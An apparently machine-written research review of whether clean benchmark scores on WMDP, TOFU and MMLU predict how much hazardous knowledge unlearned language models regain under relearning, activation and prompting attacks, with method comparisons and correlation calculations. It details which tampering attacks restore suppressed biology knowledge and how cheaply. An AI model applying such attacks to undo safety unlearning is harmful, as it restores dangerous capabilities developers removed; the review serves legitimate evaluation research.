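# Do clean benchmark scores predict how much knowledge an unlearned language model recovers under attack?

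## Clean scores, attacks and what prediction means here

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing part of what a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. A company may want to use it on a large language model because someone has asked the company to delete data about them, because a publisher objects to the model reproducing its books, or because the company doesn't want the model to help anyone build a biological weapon. Deleting the offending text and retraining would be more straightforward, but Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) call that impractical for models of this size in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Outside auditors also usually cannot see the training data.

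An unlearning method starts from the original model and two collections of data. The forget set holds the material whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds material whose knowledge should stay. The method adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and the result is the unlearned model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common recipe as one quantity to minimise:

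forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is lower the further the model departs from its old behaviour on the forget set, and the retain loss is lower the more closely the model keeps its old behaviour on the retain set. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses.

Ideally, an unlearned model would behave like a never-exposed model, one trained in the same way on everything except the forget set. Hardly anyone can afford to train such a model at full scale, so researchers usually use two scores from ordinary questions instead. The clean forget score is accuracy on the target knowledge and should drop to the level of guessing. The utility score measures general ability and should stay at least as high as before unlearning. "Clean" means that nobody is attacking the model while it answers.

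### The benchmarks behind the scores

Most work on hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry released with *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Random guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous material rather than the material itself. The forget set is separate from the questions. For biology, it consists of research papers on the same topics, so an unlearning method has to generalise from prose to multiple-choice questions.

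In the 2024 experiments, the method Li and colleagues proposed lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where guessing again scores 25%, and it is the usual measure of utility in this field. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this pairing, judging its new method by accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and on MMLU.

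An MMLU average can hide damage to individual subjects. Li and colleagues found that unlearning lowered college biology scores only slightly but lowered scores in virology, the harmless subject closest to the unlearned material, much more. MMLU also only requires a model to pick a letter, so it can miss broken prose. Some researchers therefore add MT-Bench, which grades longer conversational answers.

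*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing reference model in another way. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. No real text mentions these people, so a language model contains no knowledge of them until researchers fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the profiles. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on only the remaining profiles takes modest compute and produces a reference model that was never exposed to the forget set.

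TOFU's main forgetting measure, Forget Quality, compares the unlearned model with that reference. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues take the average length-adjusted probability that a model gives to several wrong answers and divide it by the probability of a reworded correct answer. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio. The ratios for all the questions form one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the never-exposed model. Forget Quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

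A high score is good here, unlike a high clean forget score, because it means the test detects no difference between the two models. Unlearning too much also counts as failure, because a model that assigns unusually low probability to the true answers differs from one that was never trained on them. In the 2024 tests, none of the four baseline methods scored above 0.01 on Llama-2-7B with the smallest forget set.

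Forget Quality is a stricter measure than accuracy, but it is still a clean one. TOFU results also may not fully carry over to knowledge from pretraining. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that two of their three methods resisted recovery much better on facts fine-tuned into the model than on facts from pretraining. They had only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, so this result is tentative.

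### Six methods that recur

Fan and colleagues sort unlearning methods into families by what the forget loss acts on. GradDiff (gradient difference) and NPO (negative preference optimisation) act on the model's predictions. GradDiff trains normally on the retain set and in reverse on the forget set, which raises the prediction error there. The reversed training has no built-in stopping point, and plain gradient ascent, which skips the retain set, often wrecks the model.

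NPO treats each forget-set answer as a response to avoid and lowers its probability relative to its probability under the original model. If r is the current probability divided by the original one, the loss that Fan and colleagues give works out to (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where β is a constant. This loss flattens towards zero as r gets small, so training pushes the probability down less strongly once the answer is unlikely.

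The next family of methods changes activations, the vectors that a network computes at each layer. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model so that its middle-layer activations on forget-set text move towards a scaled random vector, while those on retain-set text stay near their old values. Representation rerouting (RR) instead turns the activations on forget-set text away from their direction in the original model. Fan and colleagues describe TAR (tampering attack resistance) as building on RMU with meta-learning, which optimises how a model will respond to later training. The aim is a change that an attacker cannot easily undo.

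ELM (erasure of language memory) is one of the unlearning methods that teach a model substitute responses. It trains the model to match the outputs of a reference model that is given a prefix describing it as a novice in the subject.

Two of these methods can produce the same multiple-choice score but quite different behaviour. Fan and colleagues show one WMDP question on which NPO and RMU both moved the model from the correct option to the same wrong one. When the models had to write an answer out, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment and the RMU model produced an irrelevant sentence. Fan and colleagues also measured how often written answers implied the correct option across the forget questions. The rate was 70% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 2% after NPO, 16% after RMU and 38% after ELM. A clean forget score therefore depends partly on the question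 format, even before any attack.

### Attacks

Attacks on unlearned models fall into three broad classes. Fine-tuning attacks train the model further. A fine-tuning attack meant to recover the target knowledge is called a relearning attack, and its training data may come from the forget set, a related field or something unrelated. In an activation attack, the attacker reads the network's hidden activations as it runs, for instance with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to pick the answer out of them), or alters them so that the model gives the answer. Prompting attacks change only the model's input, using wording that a person writes or an automated search finds.

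Which attacks someone can use depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it a message can try prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) groups changes to weights or activations together as tampering attacks. These generally require a copy of the model, either published by the developer or leaked, but some companies sell fine-tuning on models they otherwise keep closed.

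Attack budgets vary widely between studies. Che and colleagues limit their fine-tuning attacks to 16 update steps and 128 examples. Fan and colleagues allow 100 steps on the forget set, or 250 on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Deeb and Roger fine-tune on 628 facts for six passes, then test on other facts that cannot be inferred from them, which is called a held-out relearning test. An accuracy after attack means little unless the attack and its budget are reported with it.

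### Suppression and erasure

A low clean forget score can mean that the knowledge was suppressed or that it was erased. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, but something keeps it out of the model's answers. If the knowledge was erased, recovering it is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it.

Deeb and Roger give the strictest definition. Unlearning has removed a fact if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, meaning that somebody who could inspect every weight would still have to guess. For example, suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data said so. If unlearning removed the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

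No one can compute that quantity for a real language model, but relearning speed can stand in for it where a never-exposed model exists. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes both the unlearned and the never-exposed model on the forget set, then divides the never-exposed model's gain on a given measure by the unlearned model's gain. A ratio near 1 means the two models learn at the same pace, as expected after erasure, while a ratio well below 1 means the unlearned model had a head start.

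If knowledge returns after an attack that could not have taught it, the model must have had it all along, but a failed attack does not show that the knowledge is gone, because the attack may have been too weak. Li and colleagues reasoned in 2024 that models with a low WMDP score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". That inference is in dispute. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not always require erasing knowledge, since making it hard enough to reach could suffice. This position seems reasonable for a model that outsiders can only prompt, but it is much harder to defend once the weights are public.

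### Measuring how much comes back

Let A0 be accuracy on the target knowledge before unlearning, F the clean forget score and A the accuracy after an attack. Then:

recovery gap = A − F

recovered share = (A − F) / (A0 − F)

The gap counts percentage points. The share expresses the gap as a fraction of the accuracy that unlearning had removed.

Che and colleagues, for example, tested RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 70% on WMDP's biology questions and the unlearned one 26%, a point above guessing. They summarize clean performance with an "unlearning score", which subtracts the drop in utility from the drop on WMDP and divides the result by the distance from the original WMDP score to guessing. Utility is a weighted average of MT-Bench, which counts for half, and two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and AGIEval. For this model the drops are 44 points on WMDP and 6 in utility,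 and the distance is 45, so the score is 38/45, or 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. Their strongest tampering attack then raised WMDP accuracy to 57%. The recovery gap is 57 − 26 = 31 points, and the recovered share is 31/44, about 70%.

Under the best prompting attack, the same model reached only 34%, a gap of 8 points and a share of 18%. Some of this small gap may not be recovered knowledge, because the original model, which had nothing to recover, also rose from 70% to 75% under the best prompting attack.

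Both measures can mislead because their formulas include F. Suppose an attack returned every model to exactly 57%, whatever its clean score. The gap would be 57 − F, so a plot of gap against clean score would show a perfect downward line, even though the clean score had no bearing on the score after the attack. The share would also fall as F rose. With A0 at 70% and A at 57%, the recovered share is 70% for a model unlearned to 26%, but 57% for one unlearned only to 40%. The second model looks more robust, although the attacker ends up with the same knowledge from both. Claims about prediction are therefore safest when they concern A itself.

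Deeb and Roger also report a Recovery Rate, which differs from the recovered share. It divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, without subtracting F. If the unlearned model stayed at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and the original model scored 70%, the Recovery Rate would be 36% and the recovered share would be zero.

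### Three senses of "predict"

In the simplest sense, a clean score predicts the score after an attack if the two are about equal, so a model that scores 26% before the attack also scores about 26% after it. Anyone who treats a near-chance clean score as proof that a model is safe to publish assumes this, but the RMU model above scored 31 points higher after the attack. Clean scores could still be predictive in a looser sense if all models gained about the same amount under a given attack, because one could then add that amount to the clean score.

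Clean scores can predict how models rank under attack without predicting their scores. For example, three models with clean scores of 25, 28 and 31% might reach 55, 60 and 66% under attack. The clean scores are far too low, but the order is right, so someone choosing between methods would still choose well. How well the rankings agree depends heavily on which models are compared. A pool that runs from barely unlearned to heavily unlearned models may show good agreement because the barely unlearned ones know more both before and after the attack. Serious candidates tend to have clean scores within a few points of guessing, where the order is partly noise. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of their accuracies, from two runs on 157 questions each, at up to about 5.5 points either way.

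In the most demanding sense, clean scores predict post-attack accuracy only if they improve a forecast that already uses other measurements, such as the result of an attack that takes little compute or a reading of the model's activations. A score can rank models fairly well on its own and still add nothing, if it only reflects how hard each method trained and another measurement captures that better. A score can also be a weak predictor alone but useful when combined with others. For example, a 25% forget score means something different for a model that still writes fluent answers than for one that can no longer form a sentence, and only the utility score distinguishes the two cases. The natural test is to fit the forecast with and without the clean scores and compare the errors on methods left out of the fit. Internal measurements must pass the same test, since they take more work to collect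 than multiple-choice scores.

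## How recovered knowledge is separated from new learning and guessing

Accuracy on the target knowledge can rise after an attack even when the attack has recovered nothing. If the attack data contain the answers, the model may have learned them from the data. If unlearning left the model unable to answer questions on any subject, almost any further training may raise its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the attack may only have changed which letter the model prefers or made it better at guessing.

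### Attack data that contain the answers

The most direct relearning attack trains on the forget set itself. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, fine-tunes models for one pass on TOFU's questions about invented authors, then tests them on the same authors. BLADE's own models are vulnerable to this attack. However, a model that had never read about these authors would probably also learn some answers in that pass, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge the unlearned models had kept.

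Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, kept the answers out of the attack data. They pointed out that an earlier evaluation had used the first three Harry Potter books for relearning, although those books directly answer some of its test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. In one experiment, they unlearned Harry Potter material from Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the unlearned model on excerpts that never mention Hermione Granger. When the unlearning had been light, the attack recovered her name in more than 70% of tests.

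However, attacks that leave out the answers can miss knowledge that a model still holds. In an experiment from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a test model memorised a secret, and edits to its weights then stopped it from repeating the secret. Training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. Fifty steps of training on background text from the same domain did not bring it back. The probability that the edited model gave the secret stayed below 0.0026, compared with below 0.016 for a randomly initialised control. Yet a probe still detected the secret inside the edited model with a perfect score of 1.000.

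Leaving the answers out of the attack data is also not enough if the data make them easier to guess. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on held-out questions that they say are about different people. Accuracy rose significantly, although the model had no memory of these invented authors to recover. Some of TOFU's facts hint at others. For example, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's name hints at his birthplace, Kuwait City.

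### The held-out relearning test

Deeb and Roger designed their test so that the attack data neither contain the answers nor help anyone guess them. It has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that reveal nothing about one another. Divide them at random into five parts. Four parts form the attack set, T, and the remaining part forms the test set, V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all the facts, in both T and V.
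3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers in T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Unlearning may have trained the model not to use a whole class of facts. Training on T can undo that for V too, because the same unlearning run covered both. Since T contains none of the facts in V, any accuracy on V above what guessing would give should come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

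In their main 2024 experiments, Deeb and Roger unlearned Llama 3 8B on facts written as plain sentences, then attacked and tested it with multiple-choice questions. They considered versions that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. For each attack they tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes over T, and kept the best result.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, each with 157 questions per part. Years contains questions about when 20th-century events happened. For MMLU, they grouped the exam's subjects into ten broad categories and assigned whole categories to T, V or the retain set. WMDP-Deduped contains only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They filtered aggressively to remove questions that shared a fact or tested the same skill, and most of the questions they removed did neither. Random Birthdays pairs invented names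 with random years of birth. Nobody can infer one birthday from another, but the model has to learn them by fine-tuning before it can unlearn them.

On the three datasets of pretraining knowledge, the Recovery Rate was above 88% for all three methods (GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers). The unlearned models therefore ended up close to the original model after the same fine-tuning. On Random Birthdays, the rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two.

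A data error initially hid that exception. An earlier version of Random Birthdays listed a few names more than once with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack no longer recovered most of the information from models unlearned with GradDiff or by training on wrong answers. A seemingly minor flaw in a dataset can apparently reverse this test's result.

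For Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model that had never learned the birthdays. The highest accuracy was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, and since they kept the best of many runs, luck could account for some of the difference. They describe no such control for the pretraining facts, which Llama 3 had already seen. For those facts, their claim that T doesn't help with V depends on how carefully they selected the questions, and Feng and colleagues' result shows that such a judgement can be wrong.

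The test can also miss knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not uncover V. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to conceal some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the concealed birthdays but stayed at 82% on the rest. The attack raised accuracy on the concealed birthdays to 83%, so the test can recover knowledge that was hidden quite selectively, at least in this artificial case. Researchers now also use the test to score newer methods.

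### Sentence form and topic

One would expect attack data to work better the closer they are in topic to the forget set. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similarity of sentence form matters more. They took a Llama-2-7B model that knew TOFU's authors and unlearned ten of them. Their target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They then compared two sets of attack data:

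- The same-topic set asked other questions about the target authors, such as where they were born.
- The same-form set asked for full names, but of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

Similarity between two sentences was calculated as 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and L is the length of the longer sentence. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

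After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the same-topic set recovered no names, even though its questions could mention the target authors by name. The same-form set recovered names within a few updates. It was also more effective than the same-topic set after NPO and SCRUB, a method that trains the model to disagree with its original version on the forget set. An answer counted only if it contained the author's exact full name. Such a name would be very hard to guess, so these results are good evidence of recovery.

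To explain the result, Yoon and colleagues separated each answer into its template ("The full name of the author is ...") and the name. Unlearning raised the prediction error more on the template than on the name. Fine-tuning on other sentences with the same template restored the template and, with it, the name. When they paraphrased the target questions in many ways before unlearning, the similarity of the same-form set fell to 0.22, and the names did not return once unlearning had run for 50 steps.

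Yoon and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier evidence that the topic of the attack data matters. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, had compared attack sets of high, medium and low relevance after one pass over each. The sets differed in size, so the larger ones gave the model more update steps. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the steps and recorded the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text did about as well as descriptions of the characters.

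TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so form may matter less for knowledge learned from varied text. Still, the finding affects how to interpret a held-out relearning test. Deeb and Roger's attack and test questions share a multiple-choice format, which probably makes their attack stronger. A model that resists attack data in a different format from the test questions may still have the knowledge.

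### Repairing a damaged model

Another way to avoid teaching the answers is to fine-tune on an unrelated subject. A small 2026 student project fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. In the table, ILU marks variants designed to withstand later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP is a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know".

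| Method | WMDP biology before (%) | WMDP biology after (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

The RMU model regained 41 of the 45 points it had lost, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Maths problems contain no virology and the model did not become generally more capable, so most of the gain looks like recovered knowledge.

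The GradDiff model, by contrast, was also guessing on MMLU before the attack, so its low biology score was not evidence of targeted forgetting. Fine-tuning on maths problems repaired the model as a whole, and biology improved along with everything else. The maths problems cannot have taught it biology, so its new correct answers came from knowledge left in the weights or from better guessing. Whether an attacker lifts a block on biology or repairs the entire model makes little difference to a developer deciding whether to publish the weights, but it matters for judging the clean forget score, which in this case measured general damage.

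These figures come from one model family and one attack dataset, and the results for unrelated data conflict with other work. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models unlearned with methods related to RMU. A few samples from the forget set or a related field fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples failed. Biology samples even restored cybersecurity knowledge. Differences in the unrelated data and the amount of training may explain the conflict.

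### Letters, guesses and written answers

The scores in the table are forced-choice accuracies, meaning that the evaluator takes whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model can't decline to answer, and it gets credit for the right option even if it can no longer write a sentence. Fan and colleagues found in an example question that NPO had reduced the scores of all four answer letters to similarly low values, so a small change can decide which letter scores highest. The student project's NPO and NPO-ILU models both wrote incoherent text, so their gains of 22.5 and 17.1 points are hard to count as recovered knowledge.

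Reordering the answer options shows whether a model tends to choose particular letters. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), a model answered ten questions with the options in all 24 possible orders, making 240 versions. A model that always chose the same letter would get 60 right. The tested model got 227 right before unlearning and 114 afterwards, so it had lost much of its knowledge but still did better than it would have by always choosing one letter. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a shorter check that uses four orders, with each option appearing once at each letter.

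Reordering the options does not prevent correct guesses when their wording gives the answer away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly, leaving a more robust set of 868.

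They also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, so these models approximately represent ones never exposed to that knowledge. They scored about 40% on the full set of questions, against 53% for a model trained on unfiltered data, and about 34% on the robust set, against 43%. A model without the target knowledge can therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

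Recovery can't explain some of the gains these filtered models made from training. When O'Brien and colleagues added biology documents containing deliberately false content to the last stage of training, the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biology and so better at exploiting hints in the questions. An attack on the activations also worked surprisingly well when the filtered models chose between options, but not when O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately without showing the alternatives.

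Feng and colleagues scored unlearned models in the same two ways, taking the model's answer to be either the most probable letter or the option whose text has the highest average log probability per token. After a fine-tuning attack, the unlearned models looked almost fully restored under letter scoring but not under text scoring, particularly for NPO. The gap was wider with an optimised prompt, where accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Hu and colleagues similarly found that an RMU model relearned multiple-choice answers easily, but they could not get it to complete sentences with the unlearned information.

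The student project examined the reasoning its models wrote after a different attack, which removed one direction from their activations. In a small sample of questions where the attack changed the answer, the reasoning supported the correct option in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. The other responses contradicted the chosen option, made no sense, or gave the right letter without support. Even when the answer was correct both before and after the attack, only 60 to 63% of responses had supporting reasoning. Part of the incoherence therefore comes from the unlearning itself, and a missing explanation doesn't prove that the model guessed.

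Written answers are a better guide than multiple-choice answers to what an attacker could use, although they may understate what the model knows. A model can retain a fact it can no longer express, and an attack that trains it on multiple-choice questions doesn't train it to write answers. Testing in both formats would show whether an attack had restored usable knowledge or only the ability to select an option.

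### Why the gap, the level and a control all matter

The recovery gap and the accuracy after an attack can rank two models in opposite orders. In the table above, GradDiff has a larger recovery gap than ILU-RMU (27.7 points against 23.8) but lower accuracy after the attack (54.1% against 57.8%). The fine-tuning attack undid more of the apparent forgetting in the GradDiff model, but the ILU-RMU model answers more hazardous questions correctly afterward. Because starting accuracies differ between models, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measures recovered knowledge by accuracy on held-out facts after the attack.

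A small gap and a low level can still be misleading if the model's general behaviour has collapsed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 points, while versions that had already collapsed regained little. Those versions were not robust in any useful sense, and a different or longer attack might repair them, as the maths problems did for GradDiff. Recognising such cases requires utility scores from before and after the attack.

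The final score alone doesn't separate knowledge from guessing either. The IDK-AP model ended at 40.4%, almost the same as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which could mean it has little hazardous knowledge left. But Llama-3-8B is a stronger model than theirs, and only a version of it that never saw the material would show how well it can guess.

If a model that was never exposed to the knowledge exists, running the same attack on it shows how much the attack improves scores through new learning or better guessing. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, so the text had neither taught them the answers nor improved their guessing. The models protected with circuit breaking, their name for representation rerouting, quickly lost that protection, so most of their gain must have come from knowledge they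 already had. Later evaluations express this kind of comparison as formulas.

The comparison holds only for a stated attack budget, because any model will eventually learn the material if the attack data contain it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, while Che and colleagues allowed only 16 steps. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to also disclose an "injection budget", an estimate of how much new information the attack puts into the model.

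The budget should also include how the evaluator chose which score to report. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can peak partway through an attack, and in Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment it declined after 40 steps. Reporting only the final score could therefore miss successful recovery, but reporting the best of many scores makes a high result by chance more likely. The never-exposed model should therefore get the same number of attempts.

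## Comparisons across methods: clean scores against accuracy after attack

Testing whether clean scores predict recovery requires several unlearning methods applied to the same model, aimed at the same knowledge and tested with the same attacks. Che and colleagues made this comparison using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and WMDP's biology questions. They trained the model with eight methods, using 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set. For each method, they saved eight copies of the model, called checkpoints, at evenly spaced points in training. They also included another TAR model that its developers had already published, for a total of 65 models.

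The eight methods were GradDiff, RMU, RR, ELM, TAR, RMU+LAT, RepNoise and PB&J. The last three also act on activations. RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training to RMU, so an adversary perturbs the activations during unlearning. RepNoise pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise. PB&J searches for projections of the activations that do the most damage on the forget set while barely changing the model's other outputs.

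All 65 models faced eleven attacks. Five of these changed only the prompt, using automated searches, a second language model or wording that a person wrote. The six tampering attacks were:

- a perturbation of the vectors that represent the input
- a perturbation of a hidden layer
- pruning, which removed the 15% of weights that appeared least important
- fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers
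- fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone

Each prompt or perturbation had to work for every question at once, which makes it harder for an attack to raise the score by forcing particular answers. The stated limit is 16 steps, but the appendix also lists fine-tuning runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples.

For each method, Che and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. The accuracies below are percentages.

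| Method | Clean WMDP biology | After best prompting attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

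The unlearned models all have clean accuracies between 24% and 32%, but their accuracies after tampering range from 36% to 71%. ELM has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy after tampering, which matches the original model's accuracy under the same attacks.

New learning probably explains little of this recovery. A single update on 64 passages of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one update can hardly teach a model that much virology. The best tampering attack added only one point to the original model's score.

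### What drives the unlearning score

In symbols, the unlearning score described earlier is:

S = (ΔW − ΔU) / (W₀ − 25)

Here ΔW is the drop in WMDP accuracy, ΔU is the drop in utility and W₀ is the original model's WMDP accuracy, all in percentage points. MT-Bench has the largest weight in utility because it is the only benchmark in the score that measures fluency.

In the table, ΔW ranges only from 38 to 46 points, while ΔU ranges from less than one point for PB&J to about 38 for GradDiff and TAR, whose MT-Bench scores fell from 78 to 13 and 12 out of 100. The unlearning score therefore mostly separates models that can still hold a conversation from models that can't, which has no obvious connection to whether the biology knowledge is still in the weights. GradDiff and TAR both scored badly on MT-Bench, but their accuracy after attack differed widely, at 67% and 36%.

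### Correlations across the eight methods

The Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If clean accuracy predicted recovery well, it would have a strong positive correlation with accuracy after tampering. If the unlearning score predicted recovery well, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a higher score means better unlearning.

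Che and colleagues do not report these correlations, but the rounded figures in the table are enough to work them out. With x as clean accuracy and y as accuracy after the best tampering attack:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = −34.25 / √(57.9 × 835.5) ≈ −0.16

Repeating the calculation with the unlearning score, and with some models left out, gives the following.

| Models included | Clean accuracy vs accuracy after tampering | Unlearning score vs accuracy after tampering |
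|---|---|---|
| All eight | −0.16 | +0.62 |
| Without TAR | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| Without ELM | +0.03 | +0.57 |
| Without TAR and GradDiff | −0.24 | +0.45 |

The +0.62 correlation depends too much on one or two models to be a finding about unlearning methods in general. It would be alarming if it held, since methods with better clean scores would let models recover more knowledge. It falls to about zero without TAR, and leaving out GradDiff as well brings it back up to +0.45. TAR has such a large effect because it has the lowest unlearning score and alone accounts for 76% of the variation in accuracy after tampering (637.6 of the 835.5 in the formula).

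The correlation for clean accuracy is weak throughout, and its slight negative slope depends on including ELM. The rank correlation is more strongly negative, at about −0.59, so methods with higher clean accuracy tend to have lower accuracy after attack. But many of the ranks depend on differences of one or two points.

With eight independent models, a Pearson correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about -0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations is. The table clearly shows that a near-chance clean score does not guarantee a near-chance score after attack. It provides no evidence that clean scores rank the methods correctly, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 would require about 47 independent models.

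### What eight selected checkpoints can show

The narrow range of clean scores would hide a relationship even if there were one. Suppose that clean accuracy and accuracy after attack correlated at 0.9 in a pool of models spread evenly between 25% and 70% clean accuracy. The standard deviation of clean accuracy in that pool would be about 13 points, against 2.9 points for the eight models in the table. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the textbook formula for the correlation in the narrower group is:

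r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

Here R is the correlation in the wide pool and u is the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.22. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.42 in the narrower pool. So a clean score could distinguish light from heavy unlearning very well and still correlate only moderately with accuracy after attack among serious candidates. Widening the pool can also raise the correlation. Adding just the original model, which scores 70% before tampering and 71% after, moves the correlation for clean accuracy from −0.16 to +0.27.

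Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similarly narrow range in *UnlearningSoup*. They tuned seven methods on Zephyr-7B, and all seven scored between 26.6% and 29.0% on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions combined, down from 52.8%. The methods' MMLU scores varied more, from 44.4% to 52.6%. Once developers tune every method until it scores close to guessing, the clean forget score is of little use for choosing between them.

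Accuracy after attack also falls in a narrow range for most models. Six of Che and colleagues' eight models reached between 64% and 71% under the strongest tampering attack, and the original model reached only 71%. An attack that restores nearly all the knowledge leaves little variation between methods for clean scores to predict. A weaker attack might produce larger differences, and clean scores might then predict them better or worse.

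WMDP has 1,273 biology questions (the 868 that O'Brien and colleagues kept plus the 405 they removed), so an accuracy near 26% has a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% margin of about 2.4. ELM, GradDiff, RMU and RR are all within that margin of guessing, so their order isn't informative. Over the whole group, sampling error contributes a variance of about 1.5, against 8.3 in the observed clean scores, so on its own it would weaken a true correlation by only about a tenth.

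The floor at 25% is a bigger problem, because scores fall to it whether knowledge was erased or suppressed. RMU+LAT's 32% may well reflect some knowledge that is still visible, but the difference between 24% and 26% gives no similar indication of remaining knowledge.

The way models were selected makes these problems worse. Che and colleagues tuned each method's settings partly to get a high unlearning score by the end of training, then chose the checkpoint with the highest score. Another checkpoint of the same method might have had a slightly worse clean score and resisted tampering better, but it would not appear in the table. This is a reasonable way to benchmark methods, since developers would probably choose a model in the same way, but it is a poor way to test whether the clean score predicts resistance to tampering.

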